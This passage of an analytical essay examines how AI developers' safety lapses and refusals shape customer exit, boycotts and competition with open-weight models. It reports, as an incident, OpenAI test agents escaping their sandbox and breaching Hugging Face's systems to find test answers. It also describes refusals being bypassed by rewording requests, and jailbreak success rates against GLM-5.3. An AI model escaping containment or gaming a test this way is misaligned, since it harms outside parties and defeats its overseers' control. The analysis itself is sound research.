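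| OpenAI's share | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Google's share | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek's share | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| GLM's share | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The analysis concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, which is possible but only weakly supported by the figures. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% between the second and fourth weeks, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion, and was still almost a quarter higher than in the first week, before Fable 5 existed. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, it would have processed about a trillion more tokens in the fourth week. GLM processed about 2.1 trillion that week, so even if all of those extra tokens went to GLM, more than half of its traffic must have come from somewhere else.

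GLM-5.2 also had attractions unrelated to the suspension. It was new and cost a tenth as much as Fable 5. The daily figures suggest that its launch mattered more than Fable 5's disappearance. Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 was already processing about 63 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter. (The GLM row in the table seems to leave this model out, since 63 billion a day would have been nearly 2% of the total.) If the suspension had sent many customers looking for a cheap Chinese substitute, GLM-5.1 should have gained traffic at once. Its traffic fell to 42 billion and 36 billion tokens over the weekend and was 50 billion on the Monday. It jumped to 231 billion on the Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new version.

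Traffic to OpenAI's models also rose, by about 0.6 trillion tokens between the second and fourth weeks, nearly twice as much as Anthropic's fell. Some former Fable 5 users probably went to each of these alternatives, but OpenRouter's totals don't track individual customers. They also exclude people who used Claude through Anthropic's own apps and accepted Opus 4.8. The research firm Forrester, which *Quantitative Analysis* cites, expected little direct loss of business because companies had had only three days to build Fable 5 into their systems.

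When the suspension made a leading model unavailable, much of the demand for it on OpenRouter seems to have stayed with Anthropic. The suspension was not a sanction by customers, though, because the government cut off people who wanted to keep buying.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents built on these models began escaping from the isolated test environment on 8 July to look for solutions to the test. They guessed that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, might hold the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems.

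Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company investigated an intrusion that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged. The company did not know who was behind it. The security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading closed models through their APIs. The developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

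OpenAI still had not connected its test to the breach when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led it to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. The next day it found evidence linking its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face. It made the link public on 21 July.

By Hugging Face's account, GLM-5.2 analysed the attack after other tools had detected it. The analysis was valuable because the company needed to know which passwords and keys the intruder had touched and which of its actions were decoys. Some press coverage exaggerated the model's role. The headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), for example, implies that GLM-5.2 helped stop the attack.

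TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the models that largely refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic had nothing to do with the breach, which happened because OpenAI failed to contain its agents. But Anthropic lost the resulting work to an open-weight model because of its own safeguards.

Hugging Face had commercial reasons to publicise this. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, runs a business built on open models and has opposed restrictions on them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue told Forlini that a company under attack can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged". But Hugging Face tried the closed models first, and wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

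Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared to switch. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, points out that Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models and that most organisations lack the expertise to get around a refusal at short notice. A hospital in the same position might have had to wait for outside specialists. Self-hosting GLM-5.2 also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's systems, so the model might have been the better choice even without the refusals.

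### Other customers who met refusals

Several security users have described similar experiences outside emergencies. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), Andrew Ng describes asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source agent his team had released. GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks but refused to go further, and with Fable 5 the team would have had to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng campaigns for open models and used OpenWorker to run the review, so his account also promotes the product. His complaint is still reasonable, because the team was trying to fix its own code.

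*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on the techtipsy blog, is by a senior engineer with less to promote. Claude Code found a security problem in the engineer's product that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped the work before it was finished. The engineer considered applying for an exemption, found the conditions unacceptable, and used GLM-5.3 from a hosting provider in the EU instead. The model confirmed the problem, helped to fix it and checked that the fix worked.

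Security companies have begun to plan for refusals. TechTarget describes an alliance of 15 vendors, founded in July, that wants security products to be able to switch models whenever one refuses a request. In a laboratory exercise at ExtraHop, which sells threat-detection tools, many models refused to help investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw when the request named the flaw. Most of them completed the same investigation when staff described the problem as odd network behaviour, but one major model refused every version of the request. A company that faces such refusals can send only the refused requests to a self-hosted model, using the kind of routing that AT&T uses to save money.

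A security company would want more than one supplier even if no model ever refused its requests. Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that different models tended to find different ones.

Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news report, says that some security researchers are leaving locked-down American models for open-source ones, which they like partly because they can run them locally. There is no reliable estimate of how many have left. The documented cases show that refusals cause some customers to leave, but they are little help in estimating how much revenue developers lose.

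Biologists had at least as much reason to complain. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), because the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

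Even so, there are no well-documented cases of biologists moving to open-weight models because of these restrictions. One possible reason is that Anthropic's system passed blocked questions to Opus 5, a capable model, so many biologists got an answer without changing supplier. A security engineer whose request goes to an older model may be refused again, as the engineer behind techtipsy was. Security engineers are also more likely than biologists to know how to set up another model and to write about doing so.

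Complaints, which Hirschman calls "voice", can also change a developer's behaviour before anyone leaves. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that limited its help with developing advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected only about 0.03% of traffic. But after users objected, the company agreed to make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Fortune (2026) reported.

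### Do trusted-access programmes keep these customers?

Developers have responded with trusted-access programmes, which loosen some safeguards for customers who show who they are and why they need the help. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber for security work. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved biologists versions of its models with more permissive safeguards.

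The aim is to reduce wrongful refusals without giving anonymous attackers the same help. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told AsiaOne that US developers should move from "a one-size-fits-all refusal layer toward controlled capability allocation". Such a programme makes the closed model more valuable to an honest security engineer, who then has less reason to look elsewhere.

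Anthropic's cyber programme works only if the engineer is willing to join. According to techtipsy, applicants have to provide an identity document, wait several business days, and give up any exemption they have from Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic may still turn them down. Downloading an open-weight model or opening an account with a hosting provider is far less trouble. Anthropic's conditions might seem routine to a large bank with a compliance department but not to a small company protecting its source code.

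Waiting several days is tolerable for a planned security review but not during an attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach. OpenAI said in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026) that it was helping Hugging Face's staff use its models to improve their defences. The programme may therefore have brought some of Hugging Face's work back to OpenAI. But Hugging Face also advised other companies to have a model they can run themselves tested and ready before an incident, and the reasons for that advice still apply to companies in a trusted-access programme.

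Approved customers can lose their access too. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, it also suspended Mythos 5, which it had given only to partners it trusted. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at the end of the month. This gave foreign security companies a strong reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, even if they had passed every check.

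Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published figures on how many applicants their programmes accept or how many members stay. The programmes probably keep customers who plan their work in advance and don't mind identifying themselves. They are less likely to keep people who need help immediately or object to sharing their data, and those people are also the most likely to prefer self-hosting.

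### Why caution can cost more than carelessness

A refusal harms the customer who receives it, and the customer notices within seconds. Weak protection against misuse mostly harms strangers, and customers may never learn that a criminal used the developer's model. In the promise-keeping condition, the chance of detection is therefore close to 100% for a wrongful refusal but may be very low for a skipped safeguard.

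In the earlier illustration, if customers put no weight on preventing misuse by other people, the developer loses customers by tightening its misuse safeguards but not by removing them. Of the 100 potential customers, the 80 for whom the closed model is better value buy it. None of them leave if the developer removes its safeguards. If it tightens them instead, and wrongful refusals reduce the model's value to each customer by 2 units, ten of the 80 leave, those with the weakest preference for the closed model.

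An open-weight model with few safeguards is a better alternative for customers who object to a closed developer's refusals than for those who object to its safety lapses. GLM-5.2, for example, never refused when CAISI's testers told it to build exploits. That would make it more attractive to a security engineer investigating a flaw, but less so to a customer who wanted to punish a developer for lax misuse protection. The availability of such a model can therefore strengthen the engineer's threat to leave a closed developer while weakening the other customer's.

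Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that rules restricting legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models elsewhere. Hugging Face called this "the asymmetry problem", but its own case only partly illustrates it. The attacking agents faced few restrictions because OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test, not because a criminal had turned to an open-weight model to escape a closed developer's rules.

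Several things limit how much business a developer loses by being cautious. Most customers never ask a model to examine an exploit. If only one in twenty of the 80 customers in the illustration does security work, stricter safeguards affect four of them, so the developer can lose at most four. It can keep some of those by passing blocked requests to another model or by offering trusted access. Anthropic stores customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to catch jailbreaks. It admitted that this "carries real costs for us with customers" but kept the requirement, presumably because it considered them bearable.

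Governments can also punish weak safeguards when customers don't. The largest commercial penalty in these two cases was Anthropic's loss of Fable 5 for almost three weeks, which happened because officials thought the model's safeguards were too weak. Anthropic then widened the safeguards, which annoyed more customers.

There is little sign that OpenAI lost business customers over the Hugging Face breach, although it conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The share of Ramp's business customers paying OpenAI was about the same in August as in June, though some may have stayed and spent less. Customers may also not have worried about the products they were using, because the breach happened during an internal test. The comparison is uneven because Hugging Face, Ng's team and the engineer behind techtipsy have explained why they switched,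 while nobody has collected similar accounts from OpenAI's customers.

The asymmetry is convincing as an account of incentives, and the security cases fit it well, but its size is much less certain. The movement during the Fable 5 suspension can't be separated from the launch of a cheap new model, and Hugging Face could switch more easily than almost any other company. The customers known to have switched because of refusals moved particular security tasks, and none reported closing an account with a closed developer. A developer deciding how strict to make its cyber safeguards has good reason to expect complaints and some lost work, but not yet a large fall in revenue.

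## Does leaving for a less safe model do more harm than it prevents?

When a company leaves a closed developer for a less safe open-weight model, its own users may be less protected, and some of its money may go to a less careful developer. But leaving also puts pressure on the developer that broke its promise and reduces the money available for building the most advanced AI systems. These effects vary greatly in size. One of the most feared harms, easier misuse by criminals, is small when most honest firms switch.

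### Does an honest firm's move make misuse easier?

An accountancy firm that switches from a closed model to GLM-5.2 does not make GLM-5.2 more available to criminals. Z.ai has already published the weights, so fraudsters can download them anyway. The closed developer also gets no worse at catching fraudsters, because it can still monitor its remaining users.

Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, makes a similar argument about closed developers' power to cut off access. Developers can cut off only their own customers, and Krikorian says that the people they fear most "were never customers". Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI. The claim is too sweeping, since some criminals do try to use closed models. But it is true that moving an honest firm's bookkeeping to an open-weight model doesn't release a dangerous user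 from supervision.

The argument is weaker if the firm's own users can misuse its product. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant to 100,000 people and runs it on a closed model. The developer's classifiers check those people's requests. If the company switches to hosting an open-weight model itself and installs no filters, a user who wants help with a scam no longer has to get past the classifiers. That user could already have downloaded an open-weight model, but many people who would misuse a convenient app wouldn't take the trouble to set up a model themselves.

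A company that leaves a closed developer needs to replace the filters it gives up if the public can type anything into its product, but it has much less to replace if it uses a model only to sort its own invoices.

### Where the money goes

Customers may also contribute to misuse indirectly if their payments fund the next, more capable open-weight release. Krikorian cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but account for only about 4% of the revenue. If so, they bring in about a twelfth as much as closed models for the same amount of work, and a company that moved $1 million worth of work to open models would pay about $83,000. A hosting provider might keep most of this, and the model's developer would receive nothing directly from a customer who self-hosted.

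But developers can publish weights for reasons other than sales. Krikorian describes China as using open-source AI to spread its technology through global markets. A government or investor with that aim might pay for another release because many companies had adopted the last one, even if few of them had paid for it. Customers who leave over a lapse probably still add little to that adoption, because far more companies adopt open-weight models to save money.

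The closed developer loses the whole $1 million. People who believe AI is advancing too quickly to control may see this as a benefit, because slower progress would give safety researchers more time. But that revenue also pays for the developer's safety work. If the money moved to a careless closed rival, frontier development could continue at the same speed under worse management. For a company as large as OpenAI, $1 million is about 0.002% of annual sales, so one departure has little effect on the pace of AI development. It matters more whether departures persuade the developer to keep its promises.

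### How likely does a correction have to be?

In the earlier illustration of who leaves, a lapse lowers a closed developer's safety from 10 to 6, and ten of its 100 customers move to an open-weight model with safety 4. Each of the ten loses 2 points of safety by moving, a total of 20 points per period. If their departure persuades the developer to correct the lapse, the 90 customers who stayed go from 6 back to 10, a total gain of 360 points per period.

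Let x be the amount by which leaving raises the chance of a correction. Leaving does more good than harm if

360 × x > 20

or if x is more than about 5.6 percentage points. The required increase changes with the quality of the alternative and the number of customers who stay.

| Case | Loss from leaving | Gain from a correction | Increase in chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 leave for safety 4, 90 stay | 20 | 360 | 5.6 points |
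| 10 leave for safety 2, 90 stay | 40 | 360 | 11.1 points |
| 10 leave for safety 0, 90 stay | 60 | 360 | 16.7 points |
| 10 leave for safety 4, 30 stay | 20 | 120 | 16.7 points |
| 50 leave for safety 4, 50 stay | 100 | 200 | 50 points |
| 10 leave for safety 8, 90 stay | None (a gain of 20) | 360 | None |

Leaving is harder to justify when the alternative is less safe, but the number of customers who stay can matter just as much, because they benefit if the developer changes. Ten customers who leave a developer with few other customers give up as much safety as ten who leave one with many, but fewer people benefit if the developer changes in response. A mass departure also leaves fewer customers to benefit, although it is more likely to pressure the developer into changing.

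The table assumes that departing customers never come back. If they all return after a correction, they share in the gain, and the required chance of a correction falls from 5.6% to 4.8% when ten leave and from 50% to 20% when fifty leave. A protest therefore does more good if customers can easily reverse it, which is one reason to keep the old connection working and avoid a long contract with the new supplier.

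These figures also assume that the developer would never correct the lapse unless customers left. If it already had a 20% chance of doing so, perhaps because regulators were asking questions, the ten customers might have got safety 10 by staying. If they never returned, their departure would then have to raise the chance of a correction by 7.8 percentage points instead of 5.6. A delay would also raise the required chance. Suppose the developer would correct the lapse only if customers left, and took four years to do so. Over ten years, the 90 remaining customers would gain 2,160 points and the ten who left would lose 200, so the required chance would be 9.3%.

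A single small customer who leaves quietly almost certainly does not raise the chance of a correction by this much. The required increase is smaller for one customer, only half a percentage point, because leaving loses 2 points while a correction could gain 396 for the other 99. But a developer with thousands of customers may not even notice that one has left. It is more likely to respond to a large buyer, or to several buyers that leave together and state which broken promise they want it to fix. A company that leaves over a lapse but tells the developer it is cutting costs loses just as much safety and has much less influence.

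Customers can also reduce the loss of safety by choosing what to move. Suppose each of the ten moves only half of its spending and picks work with little exposure to attack, such as translating its own brochures. If this lowers each customer's safety by half a point instead of 2, the total loss is 5 points and the required increase is 1.4 percentage points. The developer loses half as much revenue, so the pressure on it is weaker, but the partial move is worthwhile if that pressure is at least a quarter as effective as a full move would need to be.

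### Why catastrophic risks do not add up in this way

The points in the example measure how well each customer and its users are protected. Adding them up is reasonable for harms such as agent hijacking, because one company's stolen invoices are separate from another's. Counting every customer equally is crude, since a hospital has more to lose than a brochure designer, but a more careful calculation could give the hospital more weight.

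Averaging safety over customers doesn't work for a disaster that would affect everyone. If a developer lost control of a very capable AI system, the 10 customers who had left would be in as much danger as the 90 who had stayed. The chance of losing control depends mainly on how the developer builds and tests its most capable systems, not on how many customers use them. The average could even hide the danger, because it might improve while one developer became far more reckless.

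For such risks, the benefit and harm of leaving are changes in the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a correction would lower that chance by one in 10,000, and some customers leaving makes a correction 5 percentage points more likely. Their leaving then lowers the chance by five in a million. It would do harm on balance if their support for a careless open-weight developer raised the chance by more than this, but nobody can measure either number with useful accuracy.

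The harm and benefit of leaving are both uncertain, but one can still outweigh the other. An honest customer who self-hosts an existing model seems unlikely to add much to catastrophic risk, because they pay its developer nothing and give no new person access to it. The benefit may also be very small, but everyone gains if the closed developer they left changes how it tests its systems. A very large customer could do more harm than good if it paid an open-weight developer to train a more dangerous model and publish the weights.

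### How much activity moves elsewhere in other markets?

In the worked example, displacement is complete, because all of the departing customers' work moves to the less safe model. Research on other markets has found that only some of the activity moves and the rest disappears.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied US states that began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023. Pornhub, the largest site, added checks there but blocked visitors from nearly all the other states that passed such laws. XVideos, a large Czech competitor, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone. Lang and colleagues used Google search data to estimate how people in these states would have searched without the laws, based on patterns in states that had not adopted them.

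Over three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than this estimate, and searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher. Searches for VPNs, which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, rose 23.6%. In a separate analysis, the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, found that VPN searches jumped 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

The two main percentages are similar, but Pornhub originally had about three times as many searches as XVideos. If Pornhub started with 300 and XVideos with 100, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained about 48. About a third of Pornhub's loss was therefore displacement, and the rest was a net fall in searches. The true share of displacement could be higher, because the two sites had only about 40% of the market and some people used VPNs to keep visiting Pornhub. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), the journal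 version of the study, has the same main estimates.

If AI customers behaved similarly, leaving would do less harm than in the worked example. Suppose a third of the ten customers' work went to the open-weight model and the rest to a closed model with safety 6. The loss would fall from 20 points to 6.7, and the required increase in the chance of a correction would fall to 1.9 percentage points. But people left Pornhub because the new checks were inconvenient or because it had shut them out. They were more like the security engineers who left closed AI developers over refusals than like customers who want a developer to be more careful. People can also watch less pornography, while a company that has built its customer service around an AI model usually still needs the work done. Businesses are therefore more likely to move all their work to other models, although they need not all choose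 the least safe one.

Online communities are a better comparison for users whom a closed developer bans. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that the discussion site Reddit had sanctioned for toxic content. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and in February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting. Each community had already set up its own website or soon did. The study used more than six million posts to compare the 120 days before and after each move.

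After the move, average daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and by 73% for Incels. The average number of posts per member rose, but this was because the most active people were the most likely to move. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched members who kept the same username and found that they typically posted less than before, by about 43% in The_Donald and 31% in Incels.

However, the share of matched The_Donald members' posts that an automated classifier rated as toxic rose by about 32%. The change for Incels was not statistically significant. Combined with the fall in posting, this suggests that matched members of The_Donald wrote about a quarter fewer toxic posts on average, although the toxicity figure covers only people who had written toxic posts on both sites. Still, it isn't clear that society was better off, because a smaller and more extreme group might do more damage. Horta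 Ribeiro and colleagues say they cannot tell whether halving the number of posts would be worthwhile if each user became 10% more toxic.

A closed AI developer that bans fraudsters might see a similar pattern, in which many casual offenders give up and the most determined set up an open-weight model. But these communities lost much of their audience and their supply of new members when they left Reddit. A fraudster doesn't need other users, since a downloaded model works just as well for one person as for a million. The study is even weaker evidence about an honest company that leaves by choice, since a company that uses a model for bookkeeping is unlikely to turn malicious after switching to another one.

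Palm oil shows how abandoning a harmful product can increase harm elsewhere. *Oil palm and biodiversity* (Meijaard, Garcia-Ulloa and colleagues, 2018), a report for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), reported that oil palm plantations caused up to half of all deforestation on Borneo between 2005 and 2015. Yet it concluded that switching to other oils would not guarantee a net benefit for biodiversity. IUCN NL (2018), the organisation's Dutch committee, explained that other oil crops need up to nine times as much land.

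NTU Singapore's *Banning palm oil would shift biodiversity loss* (2018) reports that palm oil makes up 35% of the world's vegetable oil but takes up less than 10% of the land used to produce vegetable oil. The other crops therefore produce 65% of the oil on at least 90% of the land. By a rough calculation, replacing all palm oil with these crops, at their average yield, would increase the total land needed by at least 38%.

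Land area is only a partial measure of harm. A later study described by the University of Exeter linked palm oil to 321 threatened species, compared with 131 for maize, 73 for soy and 65 for coconut, so a hectare of one crop is not as harmful as a hectare of another. IUCN's *Vegetable Oils and Biodiversity* (2024) also emphasises that growing methods determine much of the damage. In one Indonesian case, leaving a few natural trees in a plantation helped wildlife with little effect on oil yield. The safety of an open-weight model likewise depends on who runs it.

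The palm oil argument is strong because each additional tonne of soy oil needs more land, which someone may clear from a forest. The comparison with AI fails here, because copying model weights for another honest customer uses up nothing comparable, and criminals could already get the weights. The land estimate also assumes that the world replaces all its palm oil, and doesn't measure what shoppers have done in past boycotts.

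None of these markets gives a percentage that can safely be applied to AI, but they suggest that a protester should ask where the activity will go, how much of it will stop and whether each extra user makes the alternative more harmful. An honest company that moves to a published model usually doesn't make that model more harmful, apart from the risks to the company itself and its own users.

### Is pressure from within more effective?

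The economics paper *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares boycotts with attempts to change a company from the inside. It models companies that pollute unless they pay to become clean. The pollution harms the whole world, so purely selfish customers and investors ignore it. But some people are "socially responsible", meaning that they put a little weight on other people's welfare. They can boycott dirty companies, sell their shares in them, or keep the shares and vote for a clean-up.

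Boycotts in this model achieve less than their size suggests. Let N be the number of companies, v the share of consumers who boycott dirty products, and d the cost of cleaning up one company. Let t measure how steeply the price falls when the market has more to sell. The number of clean companies is then

vN − d × v(1 − v)/t

For example, if N is 100 and d/t is 50, a boycott by 10% of consumers makes only 5.5 companies clean, and a boycott by 50% makes 37.5 clean. *Exit vs. Voice*, a summary of the research by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, explains that a boycott lowers the price of dirty goods, so people who don't care about pollution buy more of them. Something similar could happen in AI. If a developer is short of computing power when its most conscientious customers leave, it may be able to sell their capacity to customers who had been waiting for it or who wanted a discount.

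People also have to be willing to join the boycott. One of the paper's examples is DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical for $19 million instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where it caused an estimated $350 million of harm. If every company faced the same choice, nobody would boycott or sell shares unless some people put a weight of at least 4% on others' welfare, meaning they would give up about four cents to spare others a dollar of harm.

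Voting requires much less of each person. An investor with a typical diversified portfolio worth $500,000 would have lost about 19 cents if DuPont had burned the chemical. If most shareholders cared even slightly about other people, they would have voted to burn it. A family that owned about 20% of DuPont would have lost $3.8 million and had far more reason to vote against burning it. Voting works well in the model because a majority can make all shareholders share the cost, while in a boycott only the people who join bear it.

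Still, there are good reasons not to conclude that AI customers should stay and complain. In Broccardo and colleagues' economic model, "voice" means a binding vote by shareholders. Customers have no vote, and the model leaves out their complaints altogether. The result also depends on most shareholders being at least slightly socially responsible. If most are purely selfish, boycotts and selling shares can do better than voting. And if one person controls most of the votes, other shareholders can do little.

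AI also differs from the boycott model in two ways that have opposite effects. Boycotters in the model buy from clean companies, which rewards companies that improve. Customers who leave a developer that broke its promises for a less safe AI model reward a supplier that is no cleaner, so rivals learn less about the value of keeping promises. But the harm from an AI catastrophe could be enormous compared with the cost of an extra safety test, which would make responsible customers more willing to act. In the earlier example, where a purchase caused $10,000 of expected harm worldwide, a selfish buyer would pay almost nothing to avoid that harm, while a buyer who gave other people's welfare a weight of just 1% would pay $100.

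The model also leaves out publicity, which Broccardo and colleagues consider its biggest limitation. News organisations can report on a boycott each time a famous person or company joins, but a shareholder vote gives them at most two stories. A small, determined group may therefore damage a company's reputation even if sales hardly change. One study they cite found that 24 of 90 US boycotts (27%) achieved at least part of their aim. That is well above the 5.6% needed in the worked example, but some of those companies might have changed anyway, and most boycotters probably didn't have to accept a more dangerous product.

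Workers may have more power than customers or small shareholders. Broccardo and colleagues expect refusing to work for dirty companies to be more effective than a consumer boycott if skilled employees are hard to replace. Leading AI researchers are much harder to replace than most subscribers.

### The argument over boycotting AI developers

*OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, an online essay from 2024, proposed a public petition to stop paying for ChatGPT. It argued that even a modest boycott among people in the technology industry could discourage engineers from joining OpenAI. Its complaints included OpenAI's restrictive agreements with departing staff, the loss of several safety leaders and the company's failure to provide the computing power it had promised for safety research.

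The essay also argued that customers had financial power, citing an estimate that most of OpenAI's revenue at the time came from people paying $20 a month. These subscribers would lose little by leaving, because OpenAI's latest model was available free with lower usage limits and, according to the essay, Claude was better anyway. In the worked example's terms, the alternative was no less safe, so almost any increase in the chance of a correction would have justified leaving. A company whose only affordable alternative is a poorly protected open-weight model can't rely on the same argument.

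To unite people with different concerns, the essay suggested letting each person choose which demands OpenAI would have to meet before they resubscribed. The central demands would come from the "Right to Warn" letter, which called on AI companies to let employees raise safety concerns. OpenAI could then see why customers had left, which lost sales alone don't show. But if every supporter chose a different demand, OpenAI could not know how many customers any one reform would bring back, so a short common list would probably work better.

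Critics object that such a campaign unfairly singles out one company. The essay argued in reply that OpenAI was probably the worst offender and that other developers would follow if OpenAI made a commitment. Concentrating on one company makes the financial threat larger, but it is fair only if the organisers would treat another developer's lapse the same way. A campaign that ignored equally serious lapses elsewhere would also give other developers little reason to improve.

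Another objection is that cancelling is a poor use of a concerned person's effort. Someone who gives up a $20-a-month subscription costs the developer at most $240 a year, and some heavy users may cost the developer more to serve than they pay. The person who cancels may also lose help that is worth much more to them than the subscription price. Giving the same amount to an AI safety organisation, or asking a politician to support regulation, might achieve more, although people can do both of these and still cancel. The objection is strong against quiet, individual cancellations but weaker against an organised campaign, whose effect could come mostly from publicity and recruitment.

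Customers would lose less in a boycott with a fixed end date. If the ten customers in the worked example left for one year, they would lose 20 points in total. If this led to a correction that lasted the next nine years, all 100 customers would together gain 3,600 points, so the boycott would need to raise the chance of a correction by only 0.6 percentage points to make up for that loss. A company that already uses routing software could take part without rebuilding its systems. But the developer would know when its customers were coming back and might decide to wait.

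## How do AI developers use less safe competitors to defend their own conduct?

A developer facing a boycott can argue that punishing it would hand the market to a less safe competitor. Some customers stay simply because they dislike the alternative. The argument can also keep customers who would have put up with the alternative, if it convinces them that leaving would harm the public. Regulators, investors and employees may hold back from punishing the developer for the same reason.

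Developers have mostly made this argument in advance, in safety frameworks and debates about regulation, rather than to excuse a particular lapse.

### What a developer would have to show

This defense works only if the competitor is less safe, customers would switch to it, and the developer's presence in the market makes things better.

A safety comparison with a competitor has to use the developer's standards after the lapse and concern the same kind of risk. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's evidence about the open-weight model that Z.ai released after GLM-5.2. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside confirmation matters.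 CAISI had already published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, which supports Anthropic's view that the model is unusually good at hacking. But these results are about criminals misusing a model. They would not help OpenAI defend its failure to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because weak refusals in a Chinese model don't make that failure less dangerous.

To show that customers would go to the less safe rival, a developer would need to track where individual customers went after a lapse. Nobody has published such data, and the best-known protest, QuitGPT, mostly sent people to another closed model. In the earlier illustration, the lapsed developer has a safety score of 6, the open-weight model has 4, and a closed rival with a clean record has 10. Each customer who leaves loses 2 points by choosing the open-weight model or gains 4 by choosing the closed rival.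 Even if the developer never corrects the lapse, departures make customers less safe on average only if more than two-thirds of those who leave choose the open-weight model.

The claim that a developer's presence improves outcomes is the hardest of these to establish. Anthropic has perhaps the best case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic, since governments were also pressing companies to make such promises. To prove its influence, Anthropic would need examples of rivals or lawmakers adopting a measure they would otherwise have rejected.

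An influential developer does more damage when it lowers its standards. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, expects other companies to follow Anthropic in weakening their promises. If that's right, critics should take lapses most seriously when they come from the developer whose example has the most influence.

Finally, people who make this argument often assume that a penalty would remove the developer from the market. In the earlier example of a developer with 100 business customers, the threat of losing ten was enough to deter a lapse worth $40 million. After losing ten, the developer would still have ninety and could still do safety research and talk to lawmakers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Anthropic could lose a noticeable amount of business and still compete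 at the frontier.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out what the company must do when a model becomes dangerously capable in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, or "Critical" capability, which could create new ones. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development.

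A section called "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires for a type of capability if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

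The clause neither mentions nor excludes open-weight models. A company that publishes the weights of a High model has clearly released it and can't guarantee comparable safeguards. The rigorous confirmation is also easier, since OpenAI can download the model and test it. GLM-5.3 looks like a strong candidate for a High model in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits by itself, and OpenAI had been treating some of its own models as High there since February 2026.

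If an open-weight model were the trigger, OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" would require very little. If simple attacks defeat a rival's safeguards at least 64% of the time, OpenAI's could fail half the time and still be more protective. Anyone can also remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether, so even weaker safeguards would qualify. The condition about overall risk would then be nearly the only limit, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

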